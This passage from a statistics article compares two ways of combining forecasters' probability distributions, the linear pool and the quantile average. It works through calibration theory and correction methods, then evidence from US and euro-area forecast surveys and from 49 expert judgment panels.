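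At s² = 1 the linear pool's intervals still fall short of 90 per cent, and the quantile average has the slightly better CRPS although its variance is a third too small. The reason is that the pool's width changes from month to month. It is wide when X₁ and X₂ happen to be far apart and narrow when they are close, but the size of the error does not depend on the distance between them. The expected scores have closed forms, which follow from the fact that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance w is on average √(2w/π) away from 0:

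$$\text{quantile average: }\frac{\sqrt{2s^2+3}-s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\qquad\text{linear pool: }\frac{\sqrt{2s^2+4}-\tfrac12 s-\tfrac12\sqrt{s^2+1}}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

The two are equal when s² is about 0.84. Judged by variance alone, the pool is closer to the truth when s² is below 1.25.

These differences are small next to what both averages lose by not merging the forecasters' information. Someone who saw both numbers would forecast X₁ + X₂ with variance 1 and have an expected CRPS of 0.564. Both averages are centered on half that sum, so they are too close to zero whenever home and export orders move the same way. *Combining Predictive Distributions* calls merging the information the ideal strategy, but quotes a 1995 article by Dawid and colleagues on why this is almost always infeasible: there may be too much data, companies keep it confidential, and experts often cannot say what their intuitions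 are based on.

### What decides between the two averages

The pattern in the table follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasters: the average of their squared errors equals the squared error of their average mean plus the disagreement. If each forecaster has expected squared error v and the expected disagreement is δ, the averaged mean has expected squared error v − δ. If all the forecasts are normal with variance s², the quantile average also has variance s², while the linear pool's variance is s² + δ on average. Comparing these two variances with v − δ gives three ranges for s².

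| Variance the forecasters report | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Above v − δ | too wide | too wide |
| Between v − 2δ and v − δ | too narrow | too wide |
| Below v − 2δ | too narrow | too narrow |

For Fay and Gus, v is 2 and δ is 0.5, so the boundaries are 1.5 and 1. The choice depends on how far the forecasters understate their variance compared with how much they disagree. The quantile average is right if they understate it by δ, and the linear pool if they understate it by 2δ.

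The expected disagreement in turn depends on how much the forecasters' information differs. If their errors have correlation ρ and there are n of them, then

$$\delta=v(1-\rho)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Fay's and Gus's errors share only ε, so ρ is 0.5. With many forecasters whose errors have the same variance and correlation as theirs, δ would approach 1. The quantile average would then have the right variance at s² = 1, while the linear pool would be too wide unless every forecaster claimed to be certain. So as forecasters are added, they must be more overconfident for either average to have the right variance.

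At the other extreme, suppose Gus loses access to the export figures and, like Fay, sees only X₁. They now issue the same forecast, so the linear pool and the quantile average both equal that forecast, and the error variance stays at 2. If Fay and Gus both report a variance of 1, either average has the same 76 per cent coverage as each of them alone. Averaging can't correct overconfidence that the forecasters share unless they also disagree.

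### Why a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

The first row of the table is an example of a general theorem. Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that if two different density forecasts are both calibrated, no weighted average of their densities is calibrated unless it gives all the weight to one of them. Gneiting and Ranjan, in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended this to any number of forecasters and to CDFs with jumps, and showed that the average is always too wide.

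The proof uses the usual calibration check, the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the value of each forecast's CDF at the outcome. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. A smaller variance is a sign that the forecasts are too wide.

The linear pool averages the forecasters' CDFs, so its PIT is the average of their PITs. If the forecasters are calibrated, each PIT is uniform between 0 and 1 and has variance 1/12. The average also has variance 1/12 only if the PITs are perfectly correlated, which for uniform PITs means they are always equal and the forecasters' CDFs agree at every outcome that occurs. Otherwise, the variance is below 1/12 and the pool is underconfident. For Fay and Gus, who are calibrated, the variance is 0.062.

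The argument works for any positive weights and requires only that the PITs have the right variance and range, not that the forecasts are fully calibrated. By the same argument, the pool's PIT variance can't exceed the largest PIT variance among the forecasters, so no choice of weights will fix forecasts that are all too wide. When the forecasts are too narrow, this widening is useful, which helps explain why the linear pool has done well in so many applications.

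The quantile average is also too wide when Fay and Gus are calibrated. Its PIT variance is 0.070, closer to 1/12 but still too small. Krüger proves a more general failure under a stricter standard called auto-calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, over all the occasions when she issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Quantile averages of auto-calibrated forecasts are never auto-calibrated if the outcome sometimes falls between the forecasters' quantiles.

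The quantile average can fail the stricter standard even when its width is right. At s² = 1.5, its 90 per cent intervals contain the outcome in 90 per cent of all months. In months when its mean is 1, however, the outcome averages 2 and coverage is only 84 per cent. When its mean is 0, coverage is 96 per cent.

### How disagreement biases the pool's variance

Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, start from a similar model, in which X₁ and X₂ may be correlated and both forecasters are calibrated. Their general result assumes only that each forecaster's variance equals her squared error on average. The linear pool's variance is then too large by 2δ, where δ is the expected disagreement, because disagreement lowers the averaged mean's expected squared error by δ and raises the pool's variance by δ. For Fay and Gus, the expected squared error is 1.5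 and the pool's variance is 2.5.

A forecast that is too wide on average could still be useful if it were widest when large errors were likely. Knüppel and Krüger prove that errors in the combined mean are no larger on average when forecasters disagree, provided that the forecasters' means and the outcome are jointly normal, the means are unbiased, and the weights minimise the squared error of the combined mean. Suppose Fay and Gus are both calibrated, and Fay sees 2 while Gus sees −2. The pool has a variance of 6, but its mean of 0 is exactly what someone with all the information would forecast. If both see 2, the pool's variance falls to 2, but its mean is 2 while the outcome will average 4.

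With other weights, disagreement can be informative. If one forecaster is very accurate and the other very poor, an equally weighted mean lies far from the accurate forecast whenever they disagree, so its errors are large. Knüppel and Krüger's conditions are strict. In their simulations with heavier-tailed variables, the correlation between disagreement and squared error was not zero at the best weights, but it was still lowest there.

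Because the weights affect both the mean and the width, choosing them involves a compromise. In one simulation where the second forecaster was somewhat more accurate, a weight of 0.4 on the first gave the best mean. At that weight, the linear pool's variance averaged 2.8, but the actual squared error was 1.6. Under a score that depends only on the mean and the variance, the linear pool did best with a weight of 0.24 on the first forecaster. This made the mean worse but improved the score, because moving weight to one forecaster reduces how much their disagreement widens the pool.

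Krüger later showed that the doubling holds for every kernel score, including the CRPS, and not only for variance, if disagreement means the amount by which the pool beats the average forecaster. Krüger compares a forecast's implied score, which is its expected score if the forecast is right, with its actual score. Fay and Gus are calibrated, and each has an implied and actual CRPS of 0.798. The linear pool has an implied CRPS of 0.888 and an actual CRPS of 0.708, and the gap of 0.179 is twice the expected disagreement of 0.090. The quantile average's gap is 0.103, so it is also underconfident, but less so.

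How much this matters for accuracy depends on the forecasters. Krüger simulated three calibrated forecasters, each seeing a different part of the outcome. When they were equally good, the best single forecaster had a CRPS of 1.05, the linear pool 0.96 and the quantile average 0.95. When one was about 30 per cent more accurate than the others, she scored 1.01 alone, against 1.09 for the pool and 1.08 for the quantile average. In the second case, giving the weaker forecasters equal weight affected accuracy far more than the choice of average did.

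### Evidence from inflation forecasts

Knüppel and Krüger proposed the centred linear pool, which removes disagreement between the forecasters' means by shifting each distribution so that its mean equals the combined mean before averaging. Its variance is the average of the forecasters' variances. If those are right on average, the pool's variance is too large by δ, compared with 2δ for the ordinary linear pool.

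They tested this on quarterly US inflation from 1976 to 2018, up to five quarters ahead. One forecast combined the mean prediction of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a model of the survey's past errors, and the other came from a purely statistical model. With equal weights, the two pools scored about the same one quarter ahead, but the centred pool was better at longer horizons, where nearly all the differences were statistically significant. Five quarters ahead, its average log score was 1.656, compared with 1.669 for the linear pool.

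This is clearer evidence for a narrower pool than for the theory about disagreement. Both models' variances exceeded their squared errors, so almost any method that narrowed the combination would probably have helped. One quarter ahead, disagreement also seemed to help predict the size of the errors. At that horizon, the survey-based forecast alone beat both pools.

Disagreement can also have an identifiable cause. Krüger's study of two US inflation measures combined a survey-based forecast with a time-series model. For the current quarter, disagreement made up 7 per cent of the pool's implied score on average, but 47 per cent at the end of 2008 and 52 per cent in the second quarter of 2020. In both quarters the survey forecast was correctly lower than the model's, because respondents had information from within the quarter that the model did not include. An equally weighted pool spread its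 probability over both forecasts, even though the model's was out of date.

### Correcting the width of a linear pool

The centred pool has no parameters to estimate except the weights. It equals the quantile average if all the forecasts have the same shape and spread, as Fay's and Gus's do, and is usually a little wider otherwise. For Dan's and Eve's forecasts of disease cases, its variance would be their average variance, 62.5. Centring always removes all of the disagreement, whether or not the forecasters are overconfident, so it can make a pool of narrow forecasts worse.

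The spread-adjusted linear pool keeps the forecasts where they are and changes their widths. It stretches or shrinks every forecaster's distribution around its own median by a common factor c, and then pools them:

$$G(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iF_i^{0}\!\left(\frac{y-m_i}{c}\right)$$

Here mᵢ is forecaster i's median and Fᵢ⁰ is her CDF shifted so that its median is 0. The factor c has to be estimated from past forecasts and outcomes. For normal forecasts, the pool's variance becomes the disagreement plus c² times the average variance. To give a variance of 1.5 on average, c must be about 0.71 if Fay and Gus are calibrated and about 1.41 if they report a variance of 0.5. Weather forecasters who used an early version of the method estimated values of c between 0.65 and 1.03. The method can't correct a bias that all the forecasters share, because it changes the widths of their forecasts but not the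 medians.

The beta-transformed linear pool works on the finished pool instead. It passes the pool's CDF F through the CDF of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

$$G(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\bigl(F(y)\bigr)$$

The beta-transformed linear pool has two parameters to estimate, α and β. When both are 1, the pooled forecast doesn't change. When both are 2, a pooled probability of 0.1 becomes 0.028 and one of 0.25 becomes 0.156, while 0.5 stays the same, so probability moves from the tails to the middle. Unequal values also shift the forecast to one side. *Combining Predictive Distributions* proves that some choice of α and β always gives a PIT variance of 1/12, even with equal weights, if the CDFs are continuous and rise throughout the range of possible outcomes. The spread-adjusted pool has no such guarantee. PIT values can have this variance without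 being evenly spread, so full calibration is still not certain.

Gneiting and Ranjan chose these parameters and the weights to give the best log score on past data. They tested the methods on simulated forecasts by three calibrated forecasters with partly shared information, and on two-day-ahead forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. For Seattle, they turned each of eight weather-model predictions into a normal distribution, then used 500 days to fit the methods and 559 later days to test them. The table gives results on the test data. Spread is the square root of the average variance, and a lower log score is better.

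| | Simulation: PIT variance | Simulation: spread | Simulation: log score | Seattle: PIT variance | Seattle: spread (°C) | Seattle: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | 0.085 | 1.73 | 1.992 | 0.069 | 2.00 | 2.041 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | 1.922 | 0.057 | 2.15 | 2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | 1.892 | 0.070 | 1.79 | 1.961 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | 1.886 | 0.072 | 1.77 | 1.960 |

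The plain linear pool was too wide in both cases but still scored better than the best single forecast, and both corrections improved on the pool. The two corrections scored almost the same, although one has an extra parameter. For Seattle, the estimated c was 0.77, and even the corrected pools were still too wide on the test data, as were the single forecasts.

When forecasts have similar means, the linear pool needs little correction. An earlier version of *Combining Predictive Distributions* also applied the methods to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, combining a model of changing volatility with a simple model of the mean. The estimated c was 0.94, and both corrections improved the average log score by only 0.001 over 4,298 test days. That version advises that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when past data are scarce, because errors in the estimated parameters can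 outweigh the gain from correction. It recommends c below 1 for calibrated experts and considers the plain pool useful for overconfident ones.

The extra parameters may add little, as in Knüppel and Krüger's inflation data. The beta-transformed pool never differed significantly from the centred pool, and the spread-adjusted pool was significantly better in only two of ten comparisons. At horizons of two to five quarters, centring the forecasts and then estimating a common spread factor mostly gave the best scores.

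They conclude that centring is most promising when the forecasters' variances are large enough and their disagreement is substantial but a poor predictor of the size of the coming error. Statistical models usually meet the first condition, because fitting them to past data tends to get the variance about right. People who forecast by judgement are less likely to meet it, since they often underestimate their uncertainty.

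## Forecasts of economic growth and inflation

In 2013, *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compared the linear pool with the quantile average on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. The quantile average did better. When Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison on a longer record and added a European survey, the linear pool did slightly better on most series.

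### From bins to distributions

The combined forecast that the survey publishes is already a linear pool, because it averages the panelists' probabilities for each bin. In May 2024, for example, the panelists gave an average probability of 40 per cent to core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) of 2.5 to 2.9 per cent for that year, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog.

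Panelists give probabilities for bins, so averaging their quantiles requires first drawing a CDF for each panelist. Lichtendahl and colleagues, and later Taylor and Meng, fixed each CDF at the bin edges and joined the points with straight lines. Suppose a panelist gives a 20 per cent chance to inflation between 1.5 and 2 per cent, 50 per cent to 2–2.5 and 30 per cent to 2.5–3. The CDF then passes through 0.2 at 2 and 0.7 at 2.5, so the median lies three-fifths of the way between them, at 2.3 per cent.

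| Level | Hana (%) | Ivo (%) | Quantile average (%) | Linear pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.58 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.92 | 2.61 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.83 | 3.38 | 3.10 | 3.25 |

The straight lines spread probability evenly over each bin. A panelist who puts all her probability in one half-point bin therefore gets a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, even if she is certain of the figure. This sets a minimum width for every panelist's distribution, and so for both averages.

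The minimum matters most late in the year, because the survey asks about fixed calendar years. A forecast of this year's inflation made in February covers most of the year, but by November little uncertainty remains. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, call such targets "fixed events" and consider them one reason economists have reached no consensus on the quality of the survey's probabilities, which are less widely used than its point forecasts. Both comparisons used only forecasts for the current calendar year, so each year's figure is the outcome for four forecasts, each made at a different horizon.

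### How the narrower forecast could win twice

Taylor and Meng, like Lichtendahl and colleagues, gave every panelist the same weight because the panelists' track records are too short to support unequal weights. The 2013 study by Lichtendahl and colleagues found that the quantile average beat the linear pool whether the pool was underconfident or overconfident.

Theory predicts the result in the underconfident case, since a pool that is too wide benefits from narrowing. The overconfident case is odd, because the quantile average has an even smaller variance than a pool that is already too narrow. The study's explanation is that the quantile average may still have a better shape.

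Fay's and Gus's sales forecasts are a small example of this. If each reports a variance of 0.9, both averages are too narrow, but the quantile average has a very slightly better expected CRPS. This is because the pool's width varies with how much the two forecasts disagree, not with the size of the forecast error.

The two averages can differ more in shape when they combine forecasts from a survey panel. Suppose 30 panelists forecast inflation with normal distributions that all have a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is 2 per cent for 29 of them and 5 per cent for the other. Both averages have a mean of 2.1. The quantile average is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the pool has a standard deviation of 0.73 and a separate bump around 5 that holds a thirtieth of the probability.

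The pool's variance is more than double that of the quantile average, but its central 50 per cent interval is only 4 per cent wider, because nearly all the extra variance is in the far tail. If the 29 panelists are overconfident, the pool will be too narrow in the middle, where most outcomes fall, and may still be too wide at the top. Whether it counts as overconfident therefore depends on which interval is checked. The quantile average has a more regular shape, but the thirtieth panelist raises every one of its quantiles by 0.1, whereas the pool's median rises by only 0.02.

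Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, also observe that either averaging distributions or averaging quantiles can be better in the tails while the other is better in the centre. A single score for the whole distribution combines these gains and losses.

### Biased forecasts and the logarithmic pool

Economists combine models as well as people, and for models they often use a third method, the logarithmic pool. It takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' densities at each value and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

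$$f(x)=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n}f_i(x)^{1/n}}{\int\prod_{i=1}^{n}f_i(z)^{1/n}\,dz}$$

A geometric mean is zero if any of the numbers is zero, so any forecaster who gives a value zero probability rules it out. For Ana's and Ben's temperatures, the pool covers only the overlap, from 20 to 22 degrees. With a large panel reporting histograms, there may be no value that everyone considers possible, and then the logarithmic pool does not exist.

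The logarithmic pool of normal forecasts is also normal. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the average of the forecasters' precisions, and its mean gives more weight to the more certain forecasters. With precisions of 0.01 for Dan and 0.04 for Eve, the logarithmic pool has a variance of 40 and a mean of 116 cases. The quantile average is wider and the linear pool much wider still, and both have a mean of 110.

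*Quantile aggregation of density forecasts* (Busetti, 2014), a Bank of Italy working paper, used simulations to compare the quantile average with the linear and logarithmic pools. The quantile average generally fell between the two pools. The methods differed most when the individual forecasts were biased, and the quantile average was then preferable overall. It was particularly useful when the forecasts were centred far apart.

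An invented example shows why bias can have this effect. Suppose growth will follow a normal distribution with mean 2 per cent and standard deviation 1. Model A's forecast distribution is centred too low, while model B's is centred too high and is also too narrow.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1.54 |
| Model B | 4 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Linear pool | 2 | 2.15 | 0.86 |
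| Logarithmic pool | 3.2 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Quantile average | 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The biases cancel in the mean of the quantile average, which scores close to the best possible 0.56. The linear pool has the same mean, but its spread includes the distance between the models, which comes only from their errors and not from uncertainty about growth. The logarithmic pool is closer to the more confident model, and it would have scored best if model B had been right and model A wrong. If both models had been too high by the same amount, no average could have removed the error, and a narrow forecast would have increased the penalty for it.

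Busetti's working paper combined forecasts of Italian GDP from time-series and econometric models, and the journal version, *Quantile Aggregation of Density Forecasts* (2017), added forecasts of quantiles of euro-area inflation. Taylor and Meng summarise Busetti's results as showing that the quantile average outperformed the linear pool for both quarterly growth and inflation, with weights proportional to each forecast's log score. Busetti also found that the choice of weights strongly affected how well each method performed, so these results may not hold for equal weights.

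Weights can also differ between the middle and the tails of a distribution. In *Quantile density combination*, Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2022) forecast US GDP growth with quantile regressions, which predict each quantile separately from leading indicators. They combined the forecasts using weights that varied by quantile, based on past quantile scores, and outperformed commonly used combinations. Because they changed the weights as well as what they averaged, the gain can't be credited to averaging quantiles alone.

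Wang and colleagues reviewed Busetti's study and the 2013 comparison and concluded that quantile averaging seemed preferable overall. This was a stronger conclusion than the 2013 study itself had reached.

### The re-test on five series

Taylor and Meng used US growth forecasts from 1982 to 2023 and US inflation forecasts from late 1968 to 2023. The median number of panelists was 32 for growth and 34 for inflation, though some quarters had as few as 7. They also used the European Central Bank's survey, which began in 1999 and covers growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area, with about 50 panelists a quarter. They set aside the first 12 or 13 quarters of each series to estimate the parameters of other methods, and scored the rest. The CRPS below is in hundredths of a percentage point, so 38.0 means 0.38 points.

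| Series | Quarters scored | Calendar years scored | CRPS, linear pool | CRPS, quantile average | Gain from the quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 156 | 39 | 38.0 | 38.1 | −0.2% |
| US inflation | 208 | 52 | 36.4 | 35.9 | +1.4% |
| Euro-area growth | 88 | 22 | 80.4 | 81.4 | −1.3% |
| Euro-area inflation | 88 | 22 | 66.9 | 67.9 | −1.6% |
| Euro-area unemployment | 88 | 22 | 22.6 | 23.2 | −2.9% |

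US inflation is the only series on which the quantile average still did better than the linear pool. This fits Knüppel and Krüger's finding that their narrower, centred pool did better on US inflation at most horizons. The two averages were practically tied on US growth, one of the two series in the 2013 study, and the linear pool did better on all three euro-area series.

The difference between the surveys may come from the panelists' confidence. Economists who compare the euro-area panel's stated uncertainty with its errors have tended to find it overconfident, while there is evidence that the US panel is underconfident at short horizons, which include forecasts for the current year. The extra width of a linear pool helps correct overconfident individual forecasts but is unnecessary for underconfident ones.

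The re-test also adds more than a decade of data, including the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Euro-area output fell by more than 6 per cent in 2020, which nobody answering the January survey could have expected. When an outcome lies beyond everything the panel thought possible, the linear pool beats the quantile average by the largest margin it can have on any outcome. This margin is fixed at half the difference between the two combinations in the mean distance between two random draws. But a miss of seven points adds about seven points to both scores, and averaged over 88 quarters, that is roughly a tenth of the CRPS for euro-area growth. So the January 2020 forecast gave the linear pool its largest possible lead while making the percentage gap look smaller.

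The choice of score can matter as well. Taylor and Meng judged the surveys by the CRPS, which gives some credit for probability close to the outcome. The 2013 study's theory also covers scores that depend only on the density at the outcome, and these can take extreme values when the forecasts are histograms. Hana's and Ivo's quantile average runs from 2 to 3.25 per cent, and their linear pool from 1.5 to 3.5. If inflation turns out to be 1.8 per cent, the quantile average has zero density there, so its log score is infinitely bad, while the pool's is finite. Under the CRPS, the same miss worsens the quantile average's score only slightly.

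### How much a gap of 1 to 3 per cent can show

The 88 quarters of euro-area forecasts cover only 22 different outcomes, because each outcome was forecast four times. Taylor and Meng ran no significance tests on the surveys. They did test their results for electricity prices, where they had four years of daily forecasts for each hour of the day. The linear pool did better there by 1.4 per cent, but the difference was statistically significant for only 7 of the 24 hourly series. Gaps of the same size on 22 annual outcomes are weak evidence about which average will do better next year.

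Some of the gaps between the two averages are smaller than the uncertainty in the measured outcome. The averages differ by 0.001 points on US growth and by 0.01 on euro-area growth. Taylor and Meng scored each forecast against the figure published in the first quarter of the following year, but statisticians often revise GDP growth later by a tenth of a point or more.

Taylor and Meng also tried a rule that chose, at each date, whichever average had the better CRPS so far. On US inflation the rule beat the linear pool by 0.9 per cent, capturing most of the 1.4 per cent gain. It matched the linear pool on US growth and on euro-area growth and inflation, and did 0.2 per cent worse on unemployment.

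Two forecasts with similar CRPS can differ greatly in width, because the CRPS penalises errors in spread only lightly. If a normal forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation a fifth too large, its expected CRPS is only 0.9 per cent worse than that of the correct forecast. If the standard deviation is a fifth too small, the expected CRPS is 1.1 per cent worse. For it to be 2.6 per cent worse, the standard deviation has to be about 30 per cent too small or 35 per cent too large. Someone who reads a 95 per cent interval or the chance of a recession off the combined forecast would notice errors of that size. On the surveys, the quantile average did particularly well at the extreme quantiles, even though its overall CRPS was usually worse.

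Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* that the euro-area panelists' errors also tend to be positively correlated. This limits how far apart the two averages can be. If the errors of equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of 0.9, their expected disagreement is less than a tenth of their expected squared error, and the linear pool differs from the quantile average mostly because forecasters disagree.

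The same study found that the linear pool's spread can jump because an outlier joined or left the panel, a problem that neither CRPS column shows. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European survey since 1999, more than half of them irregularly, and institutions usually average whatever answers arrive. In the example of the 30 panelists, if the one who expected 5 per cent left, the linear pool's standard deviation would fall from 0.73 to 0.5, although nobody had changed their forecast. The quantile average's standard deviation would stay at 0.5, and both means would move by 0.1. The arrival or departure of a panelist with an unusually wide distribution would change the spread of both combinations.

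Johnson and colleagues' remedy uses the answers of the forecasters who are present to estimate what each absent forecaster would have said. Over nearly 25 years of euro-area inflation forecasts, it was more accurate and better calibrated than equal-weight pooling, with the largest gains when turnover was high.

### Correcting the pool afterwards

Most economists who combine whole distributions still use the linear pool, according to a 2019 review cited by Wu and Griffin (2026) in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*. Wu and Griffin keep the pool, then correct its probabilities by passing the pooled CDF through an increasing curve fitted to past PIT values. The beta-transformed linear pool does this too, but some of Wu and Griffin's versions let the curve change over time.

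In one test, they forecast quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014 by pooling four small statistical models with weights based on recent performance. They tried 12 settings for how quickly the weights discounted past performance. The uncorrected pool failed three tests of whether its PIT values were evenly spread under every setting. It tended to overpredict inflation, and its upper tail was too heavy. A quantile average of the same models with the same weights would have the same mean, so its forecasts would be too high by the same amount on average.

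All six corrections passed the three tests at every setting. At the setting reported in detail, the best correction lowered the CRPS of 0.159 by 0.003, about 2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval was scored by its width plus a penalty for outcomes outside it, and one of the time-varying corrections improved that score by nearly 9 per cent.

Corrections can also make a pool's forecasts worse when there is little to correct. On a shorter evaluation window of 100 quarters, a test found no clear miscalibration in the same pool, and a beta correction re-estimated from all past data worsened its log score by 0.068. Wu and Griffin prove that the expected gain in log score cannot exceed a measure of how far the PIT values are from being evenly spread. Correcting a nearly calibrated pool can therefore gain almost nothing, but it still introduces errors from fitting the curve.

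## Forty-nine panels of experts

On the economic surveys, the two averages scored within 3 per cent of each other. They differ far more on panels of scientists and engineers who give probabilities for quantities in their own fields. Cooke compared them on 49 such panels held since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers. The quantile average was overconfident in more than half of the panels, which is the strongest evidence against it.

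### How a panel works

Governments and companies convene expert panels when data and models can't settle a question, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. All 49 panels used the Classical Model, a procedure that Cooke developed. Besides the sponsor's questions, the experts answer about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness, who were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef taken in 2016 tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200.

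For each question, the expert states the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which are the quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. These three numbers create four intervals, which should contain the outcome with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of the N outcomes that actually fell in each interval, the mismatch is

$$2N\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}$$

For a calibrated expert and a large N, this number follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the resulting p-value, the probability that a calibrated forecaster would show at least as large a mismatch by chance. The table gives this p-value for ten questions when the outcomes split as evenly as possible around the expert's medians.

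| Outcomes outside the 90% interval, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy (p-value) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

An expert fails at the 5 per cent level with five misses, or with fewer if the outcomes are lopsided.

Informativeness measures how concentrated the forecasts are. The analyst takes a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the outcome, and compares each expert's distribution with an even spread over that range:

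$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{r_j}$$

Here rⱼ is the share of the range that interval j takes up. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 25, 50 and 75 scores 0.37, while one whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. As a rule of thumb, doubling the score means halving the width of the 90 per cent interval.

The combined score is the product of the two scores. In performance weighting, the analyst drops experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off and weights the others by their combined scores. The result is still a linear pool, but with unequal weights.

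### The results

| | Quantile average | Linear pool | Performance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels failing at the 5% level | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Panels failing at the 0.1% level | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean statistical accuracy | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Mean informativeness | 1.03 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| Mean combined score | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Panels with the best combined score | 4 | 5 | 40 |

The quantile average's intervals were roughly half as wide as the linear pool's, and far too many outcomes fell outside them. In an earlier count of 33 panels, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016, *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*) found that the quantile average failed in 18 at the 5 per cent level and in 9 at the 0.1 per cent level. It failed at about the same rate in the panels added later.

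Only 140 of the 530 experts, or 26 per cent, passed at the 5 per cent level. The quantile average's 90 per cent interval is exactly as wide as the experts' intervals on average, so it inherits their overconfidence. It can also lie where no expert expects the outcome to be, as with Dan's and Eve's forecasts when their means are far apart. Cooke and colleagues note that experts whose intervals don't overlap are not uncommon in practice.

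Experts also tend to miss in the same direction. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined a 2018 ice-sheet panel with 20 experts and 16 questions. For every answer they found the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the outcome fell. Differences between questions explained 55 per cent of the variance in these percentiles, and differences between experts explained less than 2 per cent. On two questions the outcome fell at about the 94th percentile on average. When most of a panel is too low, a narrow forecast in the middle of the panel is too low as well.

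The quantile average doesn't always fail when experts' intervals don't overlap. Cooke compares two panels in which experts' intervals were often far apart and about equally informative. On IQearn, a panel about IQ and earnings with 8 experts and 11 questions, the quantile average's statistical accuracy (a p-value) was 0.45, against 0.70 for the linear pool. On Puig-oil, with 6 experts and 20 questions, it was 0.0000000002, against 0.88 for the linear pool. A p-value that small corresponds to about 15 of the 20 outcomes falling outside the 90 per cent interval.

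Some of the contrast comes from Puig-oil having more questions, since the same share of misses gives a smaller p-value when N is larger. But scaling Puig-oil's mismatch down to 11 questions still gives a p-value of only about eight in a million. The main difference is where the outcomes fell relative to the experts' answers, which nobody could have known in advance. Neither the number of experts nor the number of questions predicted the quantile average's accuracy well.

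### What ten questions can show

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that ten questions reveal only gross differences in accuracy. A forecaster whose 90 per cent intervals contain only two-thirds of outcomes has only about a one-in-five chance of missing five or more out of ten. Having so few questions makes it harder for the quantile average to fail, so it can't explain the 28 failures. The chi-square approximation is rough for so few questions, but it can't explain them either, because by exact calculation a calibrated forecaster who answers ten questions fails at the 5 per cent level only about 3 per cent of the time.

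The linear pool failed the test in only two of the 49 panels, but the test can barely detect forecasts that are too wide. With ten questions, if all the outcomes fall inside the 90 per cent interval and split evenly around the median, the p-value is 0.55. With 21 questions, the most in any panel, it is still 0.21, so the linear pool could not have failed in any panel for width alone. The results therefore show that it was rarely too narrow, but they do not show that it was calibrated.

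TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *More on averaging quantiles* gives a teaching example about a dike in which averaging the experts' distributions produces roughly even odds of failure, with bounds too wide to be of much use to a decision maker.

The combined score doesn't settle the matter either. Its mean is 0.15 for the linear pool and 0.14 for the quantile average, and the quantile average scores higher in about a third of the panels. The number of failures is a safer guide, because the combined score includes a p-value as a factor and so depends partly on luck. A calibrated forecaster's p-value is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a p-value of 0.9 is no better evidence of calibration than 0.3, yet it triples the combined score.

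A different score might shrink the gap. Nane and Cooke consider an outcome that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who spreads her probability evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. She considers 60 per cent of the outcomes impossible, but her expected CRPS is 0.197, only 18 per cent worse than the best possible 0.167. Cooke objects to the CRPS because it lets sharpness make up for inaccuracy in this way. The CRPS also depends on the unit of measurement, so one can't simply average it over questions about bacteria and questions about earnings. The surveys and the panels thus differ in both who made the forecasts and how the researchers scored them.

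The quantile average remains overconfident in all these checks. Neither equal-weight average uses the answers to the calibration questions, so neither gains an advantage from being fitted to the test data. The case for the linear pool is strongest when missing an outcome has serious consequences, and weaker when the user needs a narrow range and the experts are better calibrated than these were.

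### Large errors from averaged medians

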